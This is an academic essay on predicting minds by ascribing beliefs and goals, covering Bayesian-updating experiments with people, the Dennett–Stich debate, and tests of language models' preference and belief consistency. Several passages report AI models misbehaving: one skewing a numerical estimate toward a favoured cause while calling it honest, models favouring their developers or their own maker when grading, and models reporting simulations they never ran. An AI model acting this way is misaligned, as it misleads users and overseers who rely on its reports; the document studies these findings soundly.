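An observer can predict someone's beliefs with a rule other than Bayes' rule. *Divisible Updating* describes a class of rules that work as if the person held a hidden "shadow" belief. The shadow belief follows Bayes' rule, and a fixed function converts it into the person's actual belief.

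Suppose a man's actual odds are always the square root of his shadow odds. He starts at even odds and sees two pieces of evidence, each of which should multiply the odds by 4. His shadow odds go from 1 to 4 to 16, and his actual odds go from 1 to 2 to 4. His belief therefore goes from 50 to 67 to 80 per cent, while a Bayesian's would go from 50 to 80 to 94 per cent. He underreacts, but an observer who knows about the square root can predict his beliefs as exactly as a Bayesian's.

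Suppose that another man multiplies the odds by 2 or by 8, depending on his mood, when the evidence calls for 4. He is right on average on a logarithmic scale, so he is less biased than the first man. But he is harder to predict, because an observer who does not know his mood cannot tell whether one piece of evidence will take him from 50 per cent to 67 or to 89.

Real people resemble both men. In the card experiments, almost everyone revised their beliefs in the right direction, and the average perceived strength of the evidence rose steadily with its true strength. But individual answers varied widely. Augenblick and colleagues used a regression to predict how much weight participants gave each piece of evidence, compared with a Bayesian. The regression took account of the strength of the evidence, the round and each participant's own average, and explained 23 per cent of the variation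 in the first experiment, about 17 per cent in the second and 24 per cent among the basketball fans.

Only part of the remaining three-quarters or more is noise. The regression fitted a straight line to a curved relationship, and the measure magnifies small differences when evidence is weak. For example, if the right answer is 50.5 per cent and someone says 52, that person has given the evidence four times its proper weight, although the answer is only 1.5 points out. Even so, the results suggest that an observer can predict people's average answers much better than any single answer.

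Bias and noise also seem to be connected. Overreaction to weak evidence and underreaction to strong evidence were stronger in people whose weights varied more on other questions. They were weaker in later rounds, when people had more practice, and in people who did better on a short test of reflective thinking. These results are consistent with people adjusting for the imprecision of their own impressions. An observer can therefore learn something about a person's bias from how erratic their answers are.

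Some differences between people persist. Forecasters' excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.23 with their excess movement in the second half. The correlation was 0.71 among those who made more forecasts than average, whose scores were less subject to chance. An observer with a long record of someone's forecasts can therefore predict fairly well whether that person's beliefs will keep moving too much.

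That knowledge helps only slightly in predicting the next forecast. The excess averaged 0.0137 per change. If it were the same at every level of belief, a forecaster at 80 per cent would on average move to 77.7 per cent next. To predict more than this drift, the observer would have to know what news the forecaster was about to receive.

### How participants see the evidence

These comparisons with Bayes' rule assume that participants viewed the evidence as the researchers did. Shmaya and Yariv (2016) proved in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty* that if nothing restricts how people understand an experiment, any behaviour is consistent with standard updating, including apparent overconfidence and excessive attachment to old beliefs.

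A participant who looks very conservative may be updating correctly, given what she believes about where the card came from. Suppose a card should move her from 50 to 90 per cent, but she moves only to 60. She may think there is only a one-in-four chance that the card came from the chosen deck, and that otherwise the computer picked the suit by tossing a coin. The chance of seeing this suit is then 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6 if the chosen deck is the one with more of that suit, and 0.4 if it is the other, so Bayes' rule gives 60 per cent.

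Even stranger responses can fit Bayesian updating. Suppose a man becomes more confident that the green deck is in use whether he sees a spade or a diamond. A Bayesian who was certain he would see one of the two suits could not respond this way, because his possible new beliefs must average out to his old one. He could if he thought the computer might show no card and would have taken that as evidence for the purple deck.

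Like the theorem that every system has a goal, this result relies on letting the observer fill in the details after seeing the answers. To test for Bayesian updating, researchers have to limit in advance which beliefs about the evidence they can ascribe to participants, for instance by assuming that participants believe the instructions. The movement test needs a similar assumption, because a voter who overestimates the accuracy of polls may apply Bayes' rule correctly to her beliefs about them and still change her mind too much.

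While the experiment stays the same, an observer may not need to know whether a participant is conservative or distrustful, because both give the same answers. But if someone draws the card by hand in front of the participant, a distrustful one should start moving to 90 per cent, while a conservative one should keep underreacting.

### The dispute between Stich and Dennett

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stephen Stich (1981) objected that people are too irrational for the intentional stance. If an observer can ascribe beliefs only by assuming that a person is rational, the observer cannot ascribe them on the many occasions when people reason badly. In one of Stich's examples, a boy sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass. A customer pays with a quarter, and the boy gives back 11 cents instead of 13. People ordinarily suppose that he has some false belief about the price, the coins or the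 sum. An ideally rational boy who knew the price and the coins would have given the right change.

Dennett replied in *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981) that there may be no fact about exactly which false belief the boy has. When people reason badly, the intentional stance no longer gives clear results, and explaining the mistake requires examining how the boy does arithmetic. In 1971 Dennett had likewise left the prediction of malfunctions to the physical stance. He added in his reply that psychologists make people seem more irrational than they are, because they look for situations that provoke irrational responses.

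The last argument has some force against the disjunction effect, which did not replicate for the gamble, but less against the other experiments. Choi and colleagues gave people ordinary budget problems, and more than three-quarters violated GARP at least once. The forecasters were predicting world events, and nobody was trying to trick them.

Some philosophers have gone further than Dennett and argued that no experiment could show people to be irrational. Stich (1985) rejected their arguments. Shmaya and Yariv's theorem gives their view some support, since any way of updating beliefs can be rational given a suitable view of the evidence. But this defence doesn't help predict behaviour, because it would apply equally to someone who answered at random.

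The experiments support Stich's objection to assuming perfect rationality. They also show that an observer can drop this assumption and still use ascribed beliefs. Dennett was right that people are close enough to rational for the method to be useful, but his account of error was too restrictive. The curve from the card experiments predicts mistakes without any knowledge of the brain. It starts from what a person believed and saw, and replaces Bayes' rule with a description of how people usually depart from it. One could call this knowledge of people's design, in which case the observer is combining two of Dennett's stances.

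The correction changes the prediction for some decisions but not others. Suppose a participant sees a card that should make her 95 per cent sure of the green deck, and is then offered a bet worth taking only if she is at least 90 per cent sure. An observer who assumes Bayes' rule will predict that she takes it. An observer who uses the fitted curve will expect her to be only 88 per cent sure and to turn it down. If the bet required only 80 per cent, both would predict that she takes it.

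## Tests of AI models: consistent preferences and belief updating

Brafman and Tennenholtz expected mental-level models to suit machines because a device acts as an agent of its designer, "echoing its goals and beliefs". Suppose an engineer programs a lift controller to keep waits short, assuming that most people arrive at the ground floor in the morning. At half past eight the controller sends the empty lifts down, as if it wanted short waits and expected people to arrive there. An observer who knows what lifts are for can ascribe both the goal and the belief without looking at the code.

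Brafman and Tennenholtz call this a modelling "bias", a preference for one kind of model before any data are available, and ask what assumptions would justify it. One such assumption is that the designer's goals and beliefs are passed on to the machine.

### Programmed and trained systems

Nobody writes a language model's rules the way an engineer writes a lift's. Its developers choose a large body of text and a training signal, such as a set of answers to imitate, and training on these produces the model's behaviour. Two models built for the same purpose can therefore behave differently. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, compared two copies of a model that earlier researchers had trained to recommend flights. One copy learned from the flights users preferred, and the other from the recommendations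 of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which were sometimes wrong. The second copy behaved more like an agent with Bayesian beliefs. An observer who knew only that both were meant to recommend good flights could not have predicted this difference.

Training can also produce preferences that developers probably did not want. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, inferred from the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also found that different companies' models grew more alike in their preferences as they became more capable, and suggested overlapping training text as the cause.

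Some models, but not all, give answers that favour their developers. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had users who were considering an investment ask how likely the AI bubble was to pop. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the investment was in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias towards OpenAI. An observer can therefore treat the designer's purpose only as a first guess at a trained system's goal, and has to test that guess.

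### Fitting one ranking to a model's choices

Recent models' choices between pairs of outcomes mostly fit a single ranking. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The models chose, for example, between saving lives in one country and in another, or between two policies. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to some of each model's choices and used those utilities to predict the rest. On average, 94.4 per cent of the predictions were right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The figure was at least 88.9 per cent for every model and type of outcome.

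The method comes from Mazeika and colleagues. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with a mean μ and a variance σ², so that a model can sometimes choose the outcome it usually ranks lower. The probability that it chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x 84 per cent of the time. If both variances are 2, it does so only 69 per cent of the time.

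Mazeika and colleagues applied this to 23 older models and 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. The utilities fitted the choices of more capable models better. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle in less than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes, compared with a quarter for a model that chose at random between each pair. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility.

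Chen and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 with GARP, which checks whether some utility function could explain a shopper's purchases. According to Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* (2026), they gave the model budgets to divide in four areas: risk, time, social preferences and food. Its average score on Afriat's index of consistency was above 0.997 in all four, higher than people score in comparable experiments. But each problem involved only two goods, and there were fairly few budgets, which limited the opportunities for inconsistent choices. Andrews suggests harder tests, since researchers can collect far more choices from a language model than from a person.

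Choices under risk are less consistent. Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, though models that reasoned more before answering violated them less.

### Wording, order and format

A model's answers can also depend on details that should make no difference. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options and varied whether the model replied with a number or in words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of people's average answers across countries. An observer could therefore mistake an effect of the format for a difference in values.

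Newer models have the same problem. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) describes a test of how much weight models give to other people's payoffs. With the nine options in reverse order, GPT-5.4-Nano and Gemma-4-31B appeared less generous on average, while GPT-5.4 appeared more generous. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models made coherent trade-offs between risk and return but often put different weights on two identical portfolios when their labels or positions changed. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports that the choice of prompt could switch particular preferences on or off.

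Mazeika and colleagues argue that when a model's choice depends on the order of the options, the model is often indifferent between them. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked whichever option was labelled A. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues then averaged the answers over both orders, so that "always A" counted as a fifty-fifty split, and the fitted utilities predicted other choices better.

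If they are right, an observer can predict these choices too. An observer can't tell from a utility function alone which of two equally good options GPT-4o will pick, but one who also knows the model's habit can predict that it will pick A. Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B in such cases, so the observer would have to learn each model's habit separately.

Indifference also creates a problem for the method, because a forced choice between "A" and "B" leaves no way to record it. When Khan and colleagues repeated part of the study with indifference as a permitted answer, its high-level findings did not replicate. Mazeika and colleagues found that the rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed little across seven languages, different phrasings and different option labels. These results are compatible, because a ranking can be stable across phrasings and still depend on the forced choice.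 But they mean that a ranking from forced choices is a poor guide to situations in which the model can decline to choose.

People's preferences depend on framing too, so *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) suggests asking whether models depart further from a single utility function than the people whose judgements they stand in for.

### From stated preferences to behaviour

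Preferences that predict a model's answers to survey questions may not predict anything else it does. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with four kinds of writing task: essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations. They told each model that it was in a competition, and that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In one version of the prompt this was an outcome the model had ranked highly, and in the other it was one the model had ranked low. A panel of language models then judged which entry was better, without knowing which prompt had produced it. Other pairs of prompts varied something else:

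| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|---|
| funds an outcome the model ranks high | funds an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| appeals for a strong effort | makes no appeal | 76.8% |
| calls the model "world-class" at the task | calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| funds a harmful cause | mentions no cause | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The other rows show that the models could vary the quality of their writing, that the judges could detect the variation, and that the sponsor's cause could affect that quality. An observer who took the fitted utilities as the models' goals would have wrongly predicted better work for the preferred outcomes.

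Stated preferences do better at predicting which option a model will pick. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed effects or none on their task performance.

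Betley and colleagues found that a model's preferences can affect its answers even when its instructions call for accuracy alone. In one task, a user asks for an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentions a bet that will send money to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it falls on the other. In one run, an estimate below 40 million would have helped the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its figure to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly describing the answer as honest in its summarised reasoning. An observer could have predicted the direction of the error by ascribing to the model a wish to help the good cause, but not by relying on its claim to be honest.

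In this task, however, Betley and colleagues inferred the models' values from the same behaviour the values were supposed to explain. A separate task is a better test of prediction. They asked models how much they liked various leisure activities and then, in new conversations, asked them to pick at random between two activities for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. The GPT and Gemini models and some of the Claude models more often picked the activity they had said they preferred. The bias remained even when the models had a clock they could have used to randomise.

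The tiebreaker and the writing competition may have given different results because picking an activity selects the preferred option directly, whereas a better essay brings about the preferred outcome only if it wins. But this explanation doesn't neatly fit an exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. For now, an observer has more reason to use stated preferences to predict a model's choices and recommendations than to predict the quality of its work.

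### Stated probabilities and Bayes' rule

Tests of belief change usually treat a model's stated probabilities as its beliefs. *BASIL* (2025) defines "beliefs" this way and assumes nothing about the model's internal states, so these beliefs are ascribed in Brafman and Tennenholtz's sense.

Such beliefs can be tested for consistency before testing whether they change correctly. Suppose a model gives a team a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 50 per cent chance of not winning. At those prices, a bet that pays £1 if the team wins costs 60p, and one that pays £1 if it doesn't costs 50p. Someone who bought both would spend £1.10 and get back £1, whatever happened. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*, and stated probabilities allow one exactly when they break the rules of probability.

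Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in 30 sets of forecasts on political, economic and other events. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and rule allowed a Dutch book in more than half of the sets. When they asked the related questions in a single conversation, the share of sets that allowed one fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one in 30 for Gemma-4-31B.

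In one test of belief updating, a model had to identify a fictional protein from the results of up to six experiments. It received the prior probability of each of eight proteins and all the information needed to calculate how likely each result was. Models that had to answer immediately did badly. By the end, each of the five models gave the correct protein an average probability more than 30 percentage points below that given by an ideal Bayesian who chose its own experiments. The newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too high or too low a probability, so an observer who assumed they followed Bayes' rule would have predicted their best guess better than their confidence.

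Three of these models could also reason step by step before answering. When they did, their probabilities almost matched the correct ones after any number of experiments, and most of the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

In a harder version, no formula gives the answer, so it has to be approximated by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this need but had no way to run a simulation, and models without that ability reported results from simulations they had never run. When Gemini could write and execute Python code, it ran actual simulations and did about as well as the ideal Bayesian.

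In these tasks the prompt supplied the prior and the meaning of the evidence, as the card decks did in experiments with people. This is the easiest case for an observer, who can calculate the answer in advance. Filbry and colleagues also had models play Twenty Questions, guessing an animal from yes-or-no answers. There is no outside standard for how likely a given animal is to fit "Does it swim?", so they compared each model's final beliefs with those implied by its own judgements of single answers. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions in games of up to twenty.

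*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) makes a similar comparison for GPT-4o and Claude. After seeing evidence, the models reported roughly the probabilities that their earlier answers implied, though with significant deviations. Forecasts of real events are harder to keep consistent. Andrews reports that Paleka and colleagues (2025) found substantial contradictions between logically related forecasts, even in models that reasoned at length.

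Consistent probabilities help predict a model's actions only if the model acts on them. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) treats this as a separate question from consistency, and notes that a decision maker can truly hold beliefs that break the rules of probability. An observer could still predict its actions from those beliefs.

### Training on Bayesian answers

The flight experiment shows how training can change the way a model updates its beliefs. A user has fixed but unknown preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and is then told which one the user prefers. An ideal Bayesian assistant starts with a probability for every possible set of preferences and updates these probabilities after each round.

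The copy of Gemma 2 9B trained on the assistant's recommendations agreed with the assistant 84 per cent of the time. The copy trained on users' real preferences agreed 69 per cent of the time. The original model agreed only slightly more often than the one time in three expected by chance. Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either trained copy, as Bayes' rule requires when the evidence is the same.

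When the Bayesian-trained copy was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52 per cent to the assistant's second choice and 17 per cent to its last. When the other copy was wrong, the figures were 48 and 26 per cent. An observer who used the assistant to predict the first copy's choices would therefore often be close even when the prediction was wrong.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also looked for the assistant's beliefs inside the models. They could read approximate versions of them from the middle layers of both trained copies, and more accurately from the Bayesian-trained one. Transferring the Bayesian-trained copy's beliefs into the other copy raised the other copy's agreement with the assistant, but not to the Bayesian-trained copy's level. The two copies differed both in their beliefs and in how they turned beliefs into recommendations, so someone who corrected only the beliefs they ascribed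 to the other copy would still mispredict its recommendations.

All of these tests involved flights. Andrews reports that Qiu and colleagues (2026), who trained the models, found that the gains carried over to new tasks. He also cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who found that training models to forecast real outcomes made related forecasts more consistent, although the training did not aim at consistency.

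### Drift without new evidence

A Bayesian's beliefs should not drift predictably. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model's beliefs do. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the prompt. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The drift was much smaller when the prompt already contained five answers the model had given independently, and further training also reduced it. Someone who ascribes beliefs to a model from its first answer may therefore be wrong about the next few, even if the model receives no new information in between.

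These sequences are short compared with a long working session. Mazeika and colleagues tested longer contexts, but only for preferences. They placed their questions after long records of software repairs, and the preference rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini barely changed. This is some evidence that unrelated material doesn't disturb a model's preferences, but it doesn't show how beliefs about a task hold up as evidence accumulates over hours of work.

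### Which system the observer is predicting

Whether a language model satisfies either assumption depends on what counts as the agent. The agent could be the trained model, the character that a prompt tells the model to play, or the model together with its instructions, tools and memory.

A model's preferences can depend heavily on the character it is told to play. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as various American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. No single ranking would fit the model's answers as both Sanders and Trump well, though each character might have a consistent ranking of its own. Playing a character can also make a model's choices less consistent. According to Andrews, Wen (2025) found that telling models to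 act as an economist or a biotechnology expert substantially increased violations of GARP.

Even when a model has not been assigned a character, a single ranking may not be the best description of its preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that cycles in a model's choices are a sign of several rankings and not just errors in one.

McGregor and colleagues describe a system by its policy, which becomes a new policy after each input. If the prompt counts as an input, the model has the policy before the prompt and the character has the policy after it. Both are legitimate objects of study, but an observer needs the character's policy to predict the next answer.

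This raises the triviality problem again, because if every prompt creates a new agent with its own goals, no two answers can ever conflict. Andrews recommends fixing a role for each batch of questions and testing consistency within the batch. The observer also has to decide in advance which changes to the prompt leave the agent the same. Reversing the order of two options should leave it the same, but asking the model to answer as someone else should not.

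Tools and memory matter more for the second assumption. Gemini 2.5 Pro updated almost perfectly with Python on a problem it could not solve without Python, so an observer who had tested only the model without tools would have ascribed the wrong beliefs to the system with them. Brafman and Tennenholtz's ranking theorem also requires perfect recall, which a model has within a single conversation as long as the whole transcript remains available to it, but not across separate conversations without shared memory. A system that carries notes from one conversation to the next remembers only what the notes contain. Filbry and colleagues recommend that AI systems for scientific research keep an explicit record of their beliefs, which would make those beliefs more consistent across conversations and let people inspect them.

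For prediction, the agent is the whole system that will act, including the instructions, tools and memory it will have at the time. This also restores part of the designer argument, because someone writes a language model's instructions even though nobody programs its preferences. In the writing competition, a plain request for effort affected the work far more than the models' own rankings did.

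Instructions don't work equally well in every system. Betley and colleagues had coding agents grade answers that one model had written but that were labelled with different models' names. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gave higher scores to answers labelled as coming from an older Claude model than to those labelled GPT-4o. OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two sets of answers. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

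## When mental-state models are worth using

People seldom satisfy either assumption exactly, so an observer has to judge whether a model of beliefs and goals predicts well enough to be useful despite its errors, and whether a simpler method would predict just as well.

### Legitimate ascriptions and useful ones

McCarthy considered it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine if the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considered the ascription useful if it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine.

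Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is clearly legitimate but only marginally useful. McCarthy considers one that turns the heat off when the room is a degree too warm and on when it is a degree too cold. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. It has no other beliefs in his account, not even about whether the heat is on. The beliefs are consistent, come from what the thermostat measures, and lead to actions that serve the goal. They are more useful for describing thermostats in general than for understanding a single one, because thermostats measure temperature in different ways but the same three beliefs describe them all.

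McCarthy holds that ascribing mental states is most straightforward for machines whose structure is known, but most useful for those whose structure is largely unknown. This is awkward because an observer who knows little about a system's structure also has the fewest ways to check the ascription. He offers some criteria for judging a whole set of ascribed beliefs from outside. The set should contain the obvious consequences of its members and be as consistent as possible. It should change in a reasonable way as information comes in, and not too fast. It should make the system's behaviour look fairly rational, given its goals. If two sets account for the same behaviour, the observer should prefer the one with fewer beliefs, and so should ascribe none to a stone or to Dennett's lectern.

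McCarthy thought that these criteria would seldom let an observer ascribe two radically different sets of beliefs to the same subject. He compared the task to solving a cryptogram, where nobody proves that a solution is unique but a second one almost never turns up unless the message is very short. This seems too hopeful, because a long record of behaviour helps only if it is varied, and the cyclist's mornings are identical.

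McCarthy shows how ascribed beliefs help find faults with the example of a shared computer that refuses to run a user's program. The computer may believe that the user doesn't want to run the program, that it has just run the program, or that the user has used up his quota. An engineer can often test these ideas with little knowledge of how the system works. But the cause of a fault may not be a belief. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house became too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. In fact, a valve had stuck, and neither thermostat was mistaken.

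### Patterns and error budgets

A model that is often wrong can still be valuable. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) explains why, using pictures made of 900 black and white dots. A program printed the same row of black bars in every picture, but with different amounts of random error. Such a picture can be transmitted by sending the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits, or more briefly by sending "black bars, with the following exceptions". Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description shorter than the full list of dots.

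How much the pattern saves depends on the errors. Besides a short description of the bars, an efficient code for the exceptions needs about this many bits:

| Share of dots with the wrong colour | Bits for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

At 50 per cent, describing the picture by its bars saves nothing. By this definition, the picture therefore contains no bar pattern, even though the program started from the same bars.

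Someone who only wants to predict the next dot can ignore the exceptions, bet on the bars and expect to lose a certain share of the bets. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the same data. Jones uses a simple pattern with many errors, and Brown uses a complicated one with few. If a correct guess wins £1 and a wrong one loses £1, Jones gains an average of 34p per bet when he is right 67 per cent of the time, and Brown gains 90p when he is right 95 per cent of the time. But if Jones can place three bets while Brown calculates one, he earns £1.02 on average in the time that Brown earns 90p.

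Ascribing goals can save far more calculation than that. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid turn on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, these cells can form a chess computer. To predict its next move from the rule, an observer would have to update a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. Someone who knows which cells stand for which chess pieces can instead predict the move by looking for the best one. This prediction can fail if the program plays badly, as any chess program might, or if stray cells wreck the machine.

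McCarthy had used the same game to illustrate his point about slow simulations. He imagined robots that live in the Game of Life and know its rule and starting position, but can never simulate their world fast enough to catch up with the present. He claimed, without proof, that a robot competing or cooperating with others would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to them.

These arguments show that a rough model can be worth using, but not that everyday ascription of beliefs and desires is worthwhile. Dennett says that even his opponents agree that it predicts people very reliably, and he contrasts it with astrology, whose patterns have made money only for those who sell them. Here too, he gives no figures. Many correct everyday predictions would also be easy to make without ascribing anything. Someone who predicts that a colleague will come to work tomorrow may be relying on the colleague's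 goals, but could make the same prediction by assuming that tomorrow will be the same as yesterday.

An overall error rate can also hide the errors that matter most. In Dennett's example, two observers of a woman, Ella, have equally good records, but only one predicts that she will decide to kill herself. Whichever observer is wrong can attribute the error to noise, as both do when they are wrong about what she orders for dinner. Dennett concludes that there may be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. Anyone responsible for Ella's safety would still need to know how well each observer predicts crises, which their records on dinner orders don't show.

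### From familiar cases to new ones

In *Minds, models and mechanisms*, Hochstein (2012) argues that models of beliefs and desires can generate predictions that models of the brain can't. He calls models of beliefs and desires *phenomenological models*, which describe and predict what a system does without specifying how its parts produce that behaviour. Water consists of molecules, but engineers predict its flow through pipes better by treating it as a continuous fluid. Similarly, he argues, someone who knows how the parts of a brain work may not know how the whole person will respond to a new situation. A model of beliefs and desires also requires no measurements, so an observer can use it when there is too little numerical data for a statistical model.

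The comparison with water shows that leaving out the mechanism can improve a prediction, but not that this happens with beliefs. Hochstein does not compare the accuracy of the two kinds of model. His example from brain science is David Marr's account of how research on vision stalled in the 1960s and 1970s, then recovered once neuroscientists began to treat certain neurons as carrying information about the edges of objects. This is weak evidence about predicting people, because a neuron that carries information about an edge is very different from a person with beliefs and goals.

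Stich objected in 1983 that ascribing beliefs and desires works for people in familiar kinds of society but fails for people in radically different ones. Hochstein replies that every phenomenological model has a limited range, and that scientists don't discard models for that reason. For example, a model of how people form verb tenses may work perfectly while the brain and vocal cords are healthy, but give no idea of what happens when either is damaged.

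That is a good reason to keep the model, but it doesn't help an observer decide whether to trust it tomorrow. Engineers can use molecular theory to work out roughly when water in a very narrow channel will stop behaving like a continuous fluid. Nobody has a comparable theory of the brain for working out when a person will stop behaving as predicted from their ascribed beliefs and goals. An observer has to find those limits by testing, and years of successful predictions in familiar cases may never have tested them. If a man walks down Left Street every day to reach a café, his behaviour will fit the theory that he likes the street for as long as the café stays there.

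### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, give a way to test whether ascribing a goal improves predictions. They compare two descriptions of a system. A *device* responds to its inputs according to a table. An *agent* takes the best available action for some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. If both descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

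P(agent | behaviour) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device)),

where M is the probability that each model gave to the observed behaviour.

In their experiments, a triangle moves up, down, left or right on a grid that contains walls and balloons. The device model assumes that each move depends only on the previous move and on what is in the next cell in that direction. It starts with no idea of the table and learns it from the triangle's moves. In any situation, the probability of a move is

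(times the triangle has made that move there + 1) / (times it has been in that situation + 4).

The agent model works out the shortest routes to a balloon. It also has to learn how reliable the triangle is, so the probability that the next move is one of the best available is

(best moves so far + 1) / (moves so far + 2).

Suppose that the only balloon is three cells to the right and three cells up, with nothing in the way. The triangle's last move was to the right. It now moves right three times and then up three times:

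| Move | Probability under the device model | Probability under the agent model |
|---|---|---|
| right | 1/4 | 1/2 × 1/2 |
| right | 2/5 | 2/3 × 1/2 |
| right | 3/6 | 3/4 × 1/2 |
| up | 1/7 | 4/5 |
| up | 1/4 | 5/6 |
| up | 1/4 | 6/7 |
| Whole path | 1/2,240 | 1/56 |

For the first three moves, going right and going up are equally good ways to reach the balloon, so the agent model splits the probability between them. The device model gives the triangle's turn a low probability because the triangle has kept going right until then. The agent model gives the whole path 40 times the probability that the device model does, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is 98 per cent.

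Orseau and colleagues applied the comparison to longer paths, with four balloons as the possible goals. Their figures correspond to these odds:

| Path | Odds |
|---|---|
| Straight to a balloon | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| In circles for 25 steps | over 200 million to 1 for a device |
| 100 random moves | 12 to 1 for a device |

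The odds for the random moves are misleading because both models did worse than guessing. Guessing, which gives every move a probability of 1/4, would have given the whole path about 20 times the probability that the device model did. An observer should therefore always include guessing in the comparison.

A small change in assumptions can reverse the result. In another experiment, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When Orseau and colleagues assumed that an agent would keep the same goal throughout, the odds were about a trillion to 1 that the triangle was a device rather than an agent. When they allowed the goal to change occasionally, the odds became about 700 trillion to 1 in favour of an agent.

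Orseau and colleagues accept that every system can be described either as an agent or as a device. Comparing the two descriptions is still informative, because the observer has to divide the probability among the possible goals before seeing what the system does. In the worked example, the goal of making exactly the triangle's six moves fits perfectly, but there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences of six moves, and there was no reason to favour this one before the triangle moved. If each sequence is an equally likely goal, the agent model gives the actual path a probability of only 1/4,096, which is lower than the device model's. So the objection that any behaviour can be given a goal has little force against a model whose probabilities are set in advance.

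The result depends on which goals the observer considers. The triangle that ran in circles counted as a device partly because running in circles was not one of the goals considered. Orseau and colleagues also describe a more general version that covers all goals and devices a computer program could specify, with less weight for those that need longer programs. The observer has to decide how heavily to penalise length. For one variant, Orseau and colleagues suggest a heavier penalty for agents, since otherwise everything might look like an agent.

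The more general version helps explain why describing machines by their goals works better for some than for others. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical rule "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that can play well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

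### Detecting a goal from efficient movement

Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka (2013) use a simpler test in *Towards Computational Models of Intention Detection and Intention Prediction*. They assume that people pursuing a goal move efficiently, and so keep getting farther from where they started. They measure the share of steps that increase this distance, which can be counted in metres or as the smallest number of actions needed to get from one state to another.

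They first tried this on computer versions of experiments that the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff published in 1995. In one, 18-month-old children watched an adult try and fail to pull apart a toy dumbbell. When the children were given the toy, they tended to pull it apart, as the adult had apparently been trying to do. Failed attempts scored between 0.83 and 1 on the measure, while aimless movements scored 0.54 and 0.56. The useful part of the scale is therefore much narrower than 0 to 1.

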